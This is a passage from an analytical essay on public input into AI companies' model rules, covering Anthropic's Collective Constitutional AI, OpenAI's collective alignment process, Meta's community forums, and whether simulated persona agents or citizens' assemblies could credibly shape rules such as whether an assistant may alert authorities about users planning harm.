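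A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it could take part, because people without this background had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. This screening made the exercise workable, but it excluded people who don't follow AI and may still be affected by it.

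Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They did not meet or debate, so the exercise was more like an opinion poll in which respondents write the questions than a citizens' assembly. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything technically infeasible, which left 275.

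One of the statements it removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because chatbots at the time could not report anything. Many AI agents can now send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a choice about values. Screening for feasibility can therefore remove questions that soon become relevant.

The researchers wanted principles that people with different outlooks shared. Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

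consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off by accepting the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

This score stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes the disputes that most need settling. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, and neither position was included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when two accepted principles conflict, the method leaves the trade-off to the model. A human assembly would probably have spent much of its time on those conflicts.

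Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has 75 principles. About half of its ideas were already in the company's own constitution. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the scientific consensus, while the other declined to answer. The public model also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

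Both were research models, but the experiment had a small effect on a released product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the public process to Claude 3's constitution, which was that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

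This is partial adoption on the ladder of uptake. Researchers would put uptake at about half if they counted matching ideas, but most of those were there before anyone asked the public, and only one principle was a change. The gap resembles the one in Brussels, where the transport plan matched most of the panel's recommendations but fully adopted few of the new ones. Like the proposals that fared better in Spain, the disability principle cost little and didn't challenge anything the company was doing.

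In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a new, much fuller document. According to Fortune (2026), the company says the document reflects current thinking and will evolve. Anthropic could make that change without the consent of the 1,002 people or anyone else.

### OpenAI: grants, rankings and three proposals

OpenAI began by paying others to develop methods for gathering public input. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced that the company's non-profit organisation would award ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The grants produced tools and findings instead of recommendations, so OpenAI had little to adopt or reject. Rappler reported that one team found people trusted a process more if it combined AI with other steps, such as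 editing by experts or a final vote. Afterwards, OpenAI said it was designing a complete process for collecting outside input and using it to train its models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an early version, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed a chatbot's behaviour. All could read English. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants did not deliberate together or review the Model Spec, the company's published specification of how its models should behave.

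To compare the public's views with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by how well they fitted the document. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as is common with rankings, guessing would produce 50%, which makes the 80% less impressive. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

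Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, partly by hand and partly with a model. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and decided which to accept. The outcomes below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), in which the consultancy OwnYourAI reproduces OpenAI's results. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

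| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | The old wording was unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

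The adopted proposal was what OpenAI calls a clarification, a wording change that brings the text closer to a principle the company already holds. OpenAI also warned that proposals to change higher-priority rules in the Spec were less likely to succeed. Public input was therefore most likely to be adopted when it required little change from OpenAI.

OpenAI's refusal is easier to defend because participants judged one conversation at a time, while the danger of tailored political messages comes from their use across millions of conversations. OpenAI also published its reason for refusing the proposal.

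Staff, advisers and investors can also influence such a decision, as the third proposal shows. A large share of participants supported erotica for adults, and OpenAI said this matched its own earlier intentions. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature and defended it against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from all three groups (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026).

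The proposal failed despite support from the public and the chief executive. The people who stopped it could resign, withhold money or damage the company's reputation, while the survey's participants could not. Shelving it may have been wise, since OpenAI admits that participants ranked such answers without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. But even if participants had been told about these risks and still supported the feature, nothing in the process would have required OpenAI to tell them why it changed its mind.

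### Meta's forums and the industry-wide forum

Meta's forums, which it ran as deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involved more deliberation than either of these exercises. The figures for the three forums on AI come from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024), Meta's list of forums, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

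| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how chatbots engage with users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Personalised agents that act without being asked |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use agents, and where they see most value in them |

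A deliberative poll produces percentages for and against a set of proposals, with no agreed text for the authority to accept or reject. It can still affect policy if the authority commits beforehand to follow the result, as South Korea's government did over the Shin-Kori reactors. Meta made a looser promise. When it released the first results, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was sharing them to benefit other companies, researchers and governments, and that it would hold a similar forum in more countries. Meta did so in October 2024.

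A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its decisions. Meta says its forums provide insights for product and policy development. It does not appear to have published a proposal-by-proposal account of what it changed as a result. Without one, outsiders can't place the forums on the ladder, though the forums may have influenced Meta's products.

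Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project. A shared forum could help if companies fear losing customers by adopting a cautious rule, because all six would learn of the same public preference at the same time. But it also spreads responsibility, since each of the six can wait for another to act on the results. One of the forum's two guiding questions, where users see the most value in agents, is one a marketing department might also ask. The organisers decided which matters were up for discussion, as the German parliament did with its nutrition assembly.

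The Collective Intelligence Project asked how far people would trust AI agents in a related round of its international survey. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it argued for haste because companies were already deploying agents and so, in practice, already making the decisions.

In the largest exercise reported in 2026, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI but did not ask for recommendations. The survey, conducted in late 2025, found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 48% placed curing diseases among their top three hopes (Anthropic, 2026). A sample this large can show differences between states, but it can't settle which of two conflicting rules the company should adopt.

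As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have changed a released model's rules on the advice of simulated participants. Google DeepMind's trials of agent representatives were only experiments. OpenAI's automated proposals are the closest thing to simulated input in any exercise that changed a specification.

### Citizens' panels on AI

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states. They finished three months of work on 22 November 2026 and gave 23 recommendations to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. Their main topics included AI, social media, citizenship education and inequality.

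AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that the Commission says the proposals will feed into its work on democratic resilience. This statement commits the Commission to very little. Two weeks later there was no uptake to measure. The breadth of the subject is a reason for caution, because the French climate convention showed how easily an authority can choose among many proposals.

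Smaller panels have a different difficulty, which is that the questions public bodies can act on most easily overlap only partly with the choices developers make about their models. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes the Brussels region's fourth citizens' assembly on climate, in which about 65 residents were to discuss responsible digital technology in autumn 2026 and send recommendations to the regional government. A regional government can change its own digital services but not the specification of a chatbot made in California. Taiwan's deliberative poll on AI, listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, also concerned a public purpose, using AI to improve the integrity of information.

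The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is aimed at the United Nations' talks on AI. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is its interim secretariat. Its supporters include groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, sent the UN recommendations for the next round of talks later that month, and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September.

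The next session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings, which also notes that access has become much easier for companies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to the G7 summit in June 2026, and a new UN-linked commission pairs chief executives with heads of state. The citizens' track, by contrast, is still an outside proposal. No authority has commissioned it, so no one is obliged to respond to it.

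### A company as commissioning authority

An AI company can act on advice much faster than a parliament can. It has no second chamber like the French Senate, which blocked the climate convention's constitutional referendum. Its managers can change a specification overnight, although they must then train the model to follow it. A company that wanted to adopt the public's recommendations in full would face fewer obstacles than any government in this record.

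It can abandon them just as quickly. A parliament must usually debate a repeal in public, and voters can remove the members responsible. Nobody outside the company can vote out the people who decide what a chatbot will say. Customers can leave, but they may not know that a rule has changed. A rule can also affect people who aren't customers, such as someone who receives a political message written by a chatbot but has never used one.

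A company also has no general legal duty to answer the people it consults. By contrast, when the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, the government had two months to respond. The government can reject every recommendation, but it must put a response on the public record, which the committee can then criticise. The people who ranked chatbot answers for OpenAI have no comparable claim to a response, and OpenAI published its decisions voluntarily.

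*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, makes a broader objection to Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which it says is clear about who decides: "Anthropic decides." It argues that some questions, such as whether militaries may use AI to identify bombing targets, belong to legislatures and treaties, and that a thorough private document can discourage public debate about such questions by making them look settled.

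Developers can argue that they have to give their models some rules while legislatures deliberate, and that published rules are easier to challenge than hidden ones. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising its approach. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and says it will be open about cases where the model departs from that vision. These are good reasons to publish a specification, but publishing one doesn't give the public any say in its content.

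### When a developer simulates its own public

Developers have an interest in the outcome of many AI value decisions. Stricter rules on personalisation or emotional attachment, for example, may reduce how much people use a product. A developer that consults living people can influence the result by choosing the questions and participants, but it can't make the participants agree with it. If it simulates them, it also supplies the model that generates their answers. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would avoid this problem because it would be independent of every lab.

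The conflict exists even when a developer acts in good faith. A developer trains its model to follow its specification, so the model may favour the existing rules when it plays members of the public reviewing them. The Anthropic experiment, which compared two models that differed only in their constitutions, offers some evidence of this. When researchers showed both models principles found only in the public's constitution, the model trained on that constitution tended to agree with them, and the other tended to disagree. This is weak evidence about simulated publics, because the researchers chose prompts likely to bring out differences and did not ask the models to play other people. But it suggests that a company polling its own model about its own rules could partly be measuring the effects of the model's training.

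OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to interpret the Spec had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected its rankings, and that a different model could give different results. In one version, a model found where the Spec's rankings differed from the participants', proposed changes and tested which ones brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed.

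OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, which it lists as a limitation. It also says that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people find those parts hard to interpret. The rankings and explanations came from about 1,000 real people, so an outsider could compare the proposals with OpenAI's published data. If a model had produced the rankings too, an outsider could check only whether the company had followed its own procedure.

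An outside body could reduce the conflict by running the simulation itself on several models that the developer did not build, though errors shared by all the models would remain. Models with public weights would be most useful, because critics could rerun the simulation and check the result.

### Whether a published promise could bind a company

A company could still bind itself, as the governments of British Columbia and South Korea did. Each government made a specific promise before it knew the result, and anyone could see whether it had kept that promise.

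Suppose a developer announces that a panel will choose between two rules on how its chatbot discusses abortion. It publishes both rules in advance, promises to adopt the winner within 90 days, and lists the only grounds on which it may refuse, such as a conflict with the law. An outside auditor then checks whether the company changed its specification, which anybody can read, and whether the released model follows the new rule, which requires access to the model and testing. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it was already using a set of difficult prompts to measure how well its models adhered to its Model Spec, so an auditor could begin with a similar test.

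Such a promise would be more precise than Macron's "without filter" promise, and a single answer to a single question would leave little to cherry-pick. Breaking it would be embarrassing, and employees who had believed in it might object, as staff did over the erotica plan.

The promise would still have weak points. The company would choose which questions to hand over, and might keep for itself the decisions that could hurt its business. It would probably pay the auditor, who might not want to lose a client. It could also withdraw the promise before the next panel, or replace the whole specification a year later. The auditor could only report this, and a company under pressure from competitors might accept the embarrassment.

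A legislature could close some of these gaps without writing the rules for chatbots itself. It could require any large developer that consults the public to publish every recommendation, reply by a fixed date and let an independent body check what changed. But the developer would still be free to reject every recommendation with a well-argued reply, as Scottish ministers were after their climate assembly.

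## Which conditions for uptake survive when the members are simulated

A company that promises to follow the public's advice must still choose who gives that advice. Suppose a developer must decide whether its assistant may alert someone when a user appears to be planning serious harm. The moderators of Anthropic's 2023 public exercise left out a similar idea as infeasible, but it is a practical question for assistants that can send messages.

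Whether to allow alerts is a question of values because any assistant that raises them would make mistakes. An assistant might, for example, recognise 90% of real plans but also raise a false alarm in 0.1% of innocent conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a real plan, then in ten million conversations it would catch 90 of the 100 real plans and flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, some of them with novelists or angry people who meant nothing by it. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. People who know these figures can still disagree about the answer.

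The developer could put the question to a citizens' assembly of 150 people drawn by stratified lottery from the whole population, have persona agents with matching profiles debate and vote, or ask 10,000 real users to brief agents that represent them. Anthis and colleagues tested groups of only five, and suggest that larger numbers could work in committees that revise one another's proposals. Ten thousand agents would fill 2,000 committees of five, so a user might struggle to trace what became of their view.

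### The conditions compared

Nobody has run these three designs side by side, so the verdicts in the table are predictions inferred from the record of human assemblies and from tests of language models.

| Condition for uptake | Assembly of 150 people | Persona agents | Agents briefed by 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has committed itself to respond | Kept | Weakened: it can cheaply rerun the exercise | Kept |
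| The question is narrow | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The recommendation costs the developer little | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The result gives political cover | Kept | Lost | Weakened: software did the arguing |
| Outsiders see the members as like themselves | Kept | Lost | Weakened: non-users have no agent |
| Members can defend the result or complain if the developer ignores it | Kept | Lost | Weakened: users missed the discussion |
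| The wider public can vote | Weakened: a company has no electorate | Weakened, for the same reason | Weakened, for the same reason |
| There is evidence of independence | Weakened: the developer pays and sets the question | Lost if the developer uses its own model, otherwise weakened | Weakened: someone must also supply the model |

The question can be equally narrow in all three designs. British Columbia's government put one finished proposal to voters, which left little room for cherry-picking. The developer could likewise ask for a single answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* distinguishes the tasks an assembly might have, including stating what society values. Here, the people or agents could decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each real plan caught. Engineers could then report whether the assistant stays within that limit.

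A recommendation costs the same to carry out whoever makes it. In the Spanish study by Font and colleagues, cheap proposals were about twice as likely as expensive ones to be fully implemented. A ban on alerts would cost almost nothing. Allowing them after human review would mean paying people to read thousands of flagged conversations, and might lead to lawsuits from users whom the company wrongly reported. The developer would therefore find a ban easier to adopt, though that could change if someone died after a conversation it had not reported.

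A prior commitment can be very effective. South Korea's government had promised to follow its panel, and it resumed building two reactors despite the president's campaign pledge. The developer could make the same promise about persona agents, but it would be easier to evade. If the first run gave an unwelcome answer, the developer could find a fault in the prompts and try again, whereas reconvening 150 people would take months and require a public explanation. Publishing the prompts and fixing the number of runs in advance would remove much of this difference. With briefed agents, the developer would have made its promise to 10,000 people who had given it their time.

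Political cover is harder to replace. In Brussels, officials used a citizens' panel to show politicians that ordinary residents supported a contentious transport plan. The developer would need similar cover whichever rule it chose. If it banned alerts and a user then killed someone, the victim's family would ask why nobody had been warned. A novelist questioned by police because of an alert would ask who had agreed to allow them. After a real assembly, the developer could point to 150 people who had heard the evidence and could explain their votes. If it pointed to persona agents, critics would reply that the company had asked its own software. A transcript of the simulation might still help a safety team persuade its managers, although a good memo might also do that.

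The least certain condition is whether outsiders would see persona agents as like themselves, because no published study has tested this. In British Columbia, voters who saw the assembly's members as ordinary people like themselves were more likely to back its proposal. Persona agents can match the census more exactly than any assembly, which might satisfy some people. But Jang and colleagues found that personas with the same demographic profile gave far more similar answers than real people do. Outsiders who learned this would have good reason to doubt that the agents resembled the public. In an Irish experiment, a large imbalance of opinion among an assembly's members removed the entire gain in perceived fairness.

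Briefed agents represent real people, but only people who use the assistant. Someone whom a user plans to attack may never have used it. A lottery of the whole population would give such people a chance to take part.

Members' ability to complain may matter less for uptake than it seems to, since the low marks that members of France's climate convention gave the government seem to have changed little. Their ability to defend a result is probably more valuable. An assembly member can answer a hostile interviewer or admit to having had doubts. The developer could prompt a persona agent to defend the verdict, but could just as easily prompt the same agent to attack it. Users who had briefed an agent could speak for themselves, but they would not have attended the discussion. Many might not know what their agent had argued, since few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion their agent had submitted.

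In another Irish experiment, a vote by the wider public increased acceptance more than an assembly did. The developer could ballot its users after any of the three exercises, but this would again leave out everyone else. Many British Columbians also seem to have relied on trust in the people behind the proposal, which voters could not do after a simulation.

Independence would be a problem for the assembly too, because the developer would pay for it and choose the question, but the members could still disagree with the company. Persona agents running on the developer's own model might be biased towards the company's existing rule before the debate began, as an Anthropic research model's answers tended to agree with the principles it had been trained on. An outside body could run the simulation on other companies' models, but its involvement may not be enough. Font and colleagues expected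 proposals to do better when another public authority was involved, since it could hold the council to account, but they detected no such effect. The outside body would probably need a specific power, such as publishing the verdict before the developer had seen it.

### Conditions that need no human members

A defender of simulation could reply that the conditions that matter most for uptake depend on the authority receiving the recommendations. In the Spanish study, support from politicians and officials was the strongest predictor of implementation. A commitment, a narrow question and a recommendation that costs little to carry out do not require human members either. If the developer promised to adopt the persona agents' verdict within 90 days, it would probably follow that verdict more closely than the German parliament followed the recommendations of its nutrition assembly, which it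 had not promised to adopt.

This is largely right as a prediction about uptake, but the same conditions would help a staff memo just as much. If a developer adopts a rule that is easy to implement and that it already likes, that is no evidence that the public, real or simulated, had any influence. The promise would also be harder to enforce, because persona agents cannot embarrass a developer that breaks it.

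A government that firmly promises to follow a simulation's result also commits itself to acting on the simulation's errors. If a government had been bound by any of the six models that reran the South Korean poll, it would have cancelled the reactors in the public's name, against the view of the people actually polled.

The alert question is also the kind of question that language models handle badly. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares members' reasons with their policy preferences, by about 0.099 in human assemblies, more than three times the gain among DelibSim's agents. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Discussion made their score worse on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The question of whether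 to report a user is more like the begging question than the bridge question, because people disagree about which considerations should count as well as about the facts.

More varied personas may not solve this. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner built personas from the answers of real assembly members, sorted into five clusters of opinion on each topic. The agents started with more varied views than human groups usually have, but discussion still did not improve their score. Human members had moved closer together on policy and, to a lesser extent, on the considerations behind it. The agents moved closer only on the considerations. Persona agents discussing alerts might therefore come to agree that false alarms do harm, yet remain as divided as before on whether to allow the alerts. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so this result is tentative.

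### Simulated drafts, human decisions

The developer could have persona agents draft the options and 150 people choose among them. This would restore political cover, members whom outsiders can recognise, and people who can defend the result. It would cost nearly as much as an ordinary assembly, which averages about £758,000, because the members would still have to meet.

The main saving would be the members' time. They could skip much of the narrowing down that Germany's nutrition assembly had to do, and start the first morning with several developed rules. Depending on the rule, the assistant might alert nobody, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, contact someone the user had named in advance, or call the police if the danger was immediate.

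Jang and colleagues see more promise in this kind of use than in simulating a population. Over a debate, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. But the researchers had no benchmark for whether the agents had covered the arguments real people make. Flechtner reports that agents rarely defend incompatible positions and tend to elaborate different parts of a shared one. They might offer five versions of "alert, with safeguards" and omit the outright ban that privacy campaigners would want. Members would need the right to add and discard options, and the organisers should also collect proposals from campaigners, victims' groups and users.

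Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide. Her objection applies to giving an assembly the final say here, but it seems weaker because the assembly would be taking a decision from company managers rather than from voters or an elected parliament. It would regain its force if the company used the assembly's result to argue that parliament should not legislate.

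### Random human checks

A rule on alerts would raise hundreds of smaller questions. The answer might change if the user is a child, if the threat is vague, or if only the user is in danger. Persona agents could answer all of these questions, while citizens' juries deliberated on a random sample of them. Leike thought people would have to keep checking some of the results to keep the simulation from going wrong.

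An outside body should draw the sample after the developer has published the simulated verdicts, so that the developer can't take special care over the ones it knows people will check. If the simulation is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, the chance that *k* checks find at least one error is:

P(at least one error found) = 1 − (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*

If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and 22 checks have a 90% chance. At about £84,000 per jury, 22 checks would cost roughly £1.8 million, more than two full assemblies. Asking people directly would be cheaper for a single question. The method makes financial sense only if the simulation answers far more questions than people could.

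Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats each jury's answer as correct. Two juries can reach opposite conclusions on a close question by chance, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the simulation was wrong. Repeating the close cases with a second jury would help, but it would double their cost.

Random checks would restore some evidence of accuracy and independence, but little political cover for the verdicts that nobody had checked. The developer could tell a victim's family that its method had passed most of its tests, but not that any person had agreed with the rule in question. It should therefore send the gravest questions to people every time and use random checks for the rest. It would also need to decide in advance what happens when a jury disagrees with the simulation. If the jury's verdict did not replace the simulated one, and similar simulated verdicts stayed in force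 without review, the checks would produce information but change no verdicts.

### Bringing users back

The people who brief agent representatives can be asked afterwards whether their agents represented them accurately. The developer could pick 200 of its 10,000 users at random and pay them to read what their agents had argued. If 20% said their agent had misrepresented them, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a serious fault from an occasional mistake. This would cost far less than an assembly and would not depend on users volunteering to check.

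Such a review would show how well the agents had represented people's original views, but not what those people would have concluded after hearing the other side. One participant in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues asked for "more human involvement and not just in the very beginning". The developer could provide this by inviting a random group of users to a meeting, adding people who don't use the assistant, and letting them question one another before voting. This would restore most of the conditions for uptake that the briefed agents had weakened, but it would amount to a citizens' assembly. The agents would add a detailed record of what 10,000 people had said beforehand, which few assemblies have.

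### A provisional rule with an expiry date

A developer may not have time to convene an assembly before a release. The average assembly takes 17 weeks, and the developer might discover only a few weeks before the release that its new assistant can contact the emergency services. It could adopt the persona agents' verdict as a provisional rule, announce when the rule will expire, and convene an assembly before then.

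This would restore a human decision, but only after a delay. Until then, the assistant might report innocent users or fail to warn people in danger under a rule that no member of the public had chosen. The product would also already be working when the assembly met, and the developer could argue that changing it would be expensive. To counter this, the developer could announce from the start that the assistant will lose the ability to send any messages on its own if the assembly has not reported by the expiry date. The developer would then have a commercial reason to convene the assembly on time.
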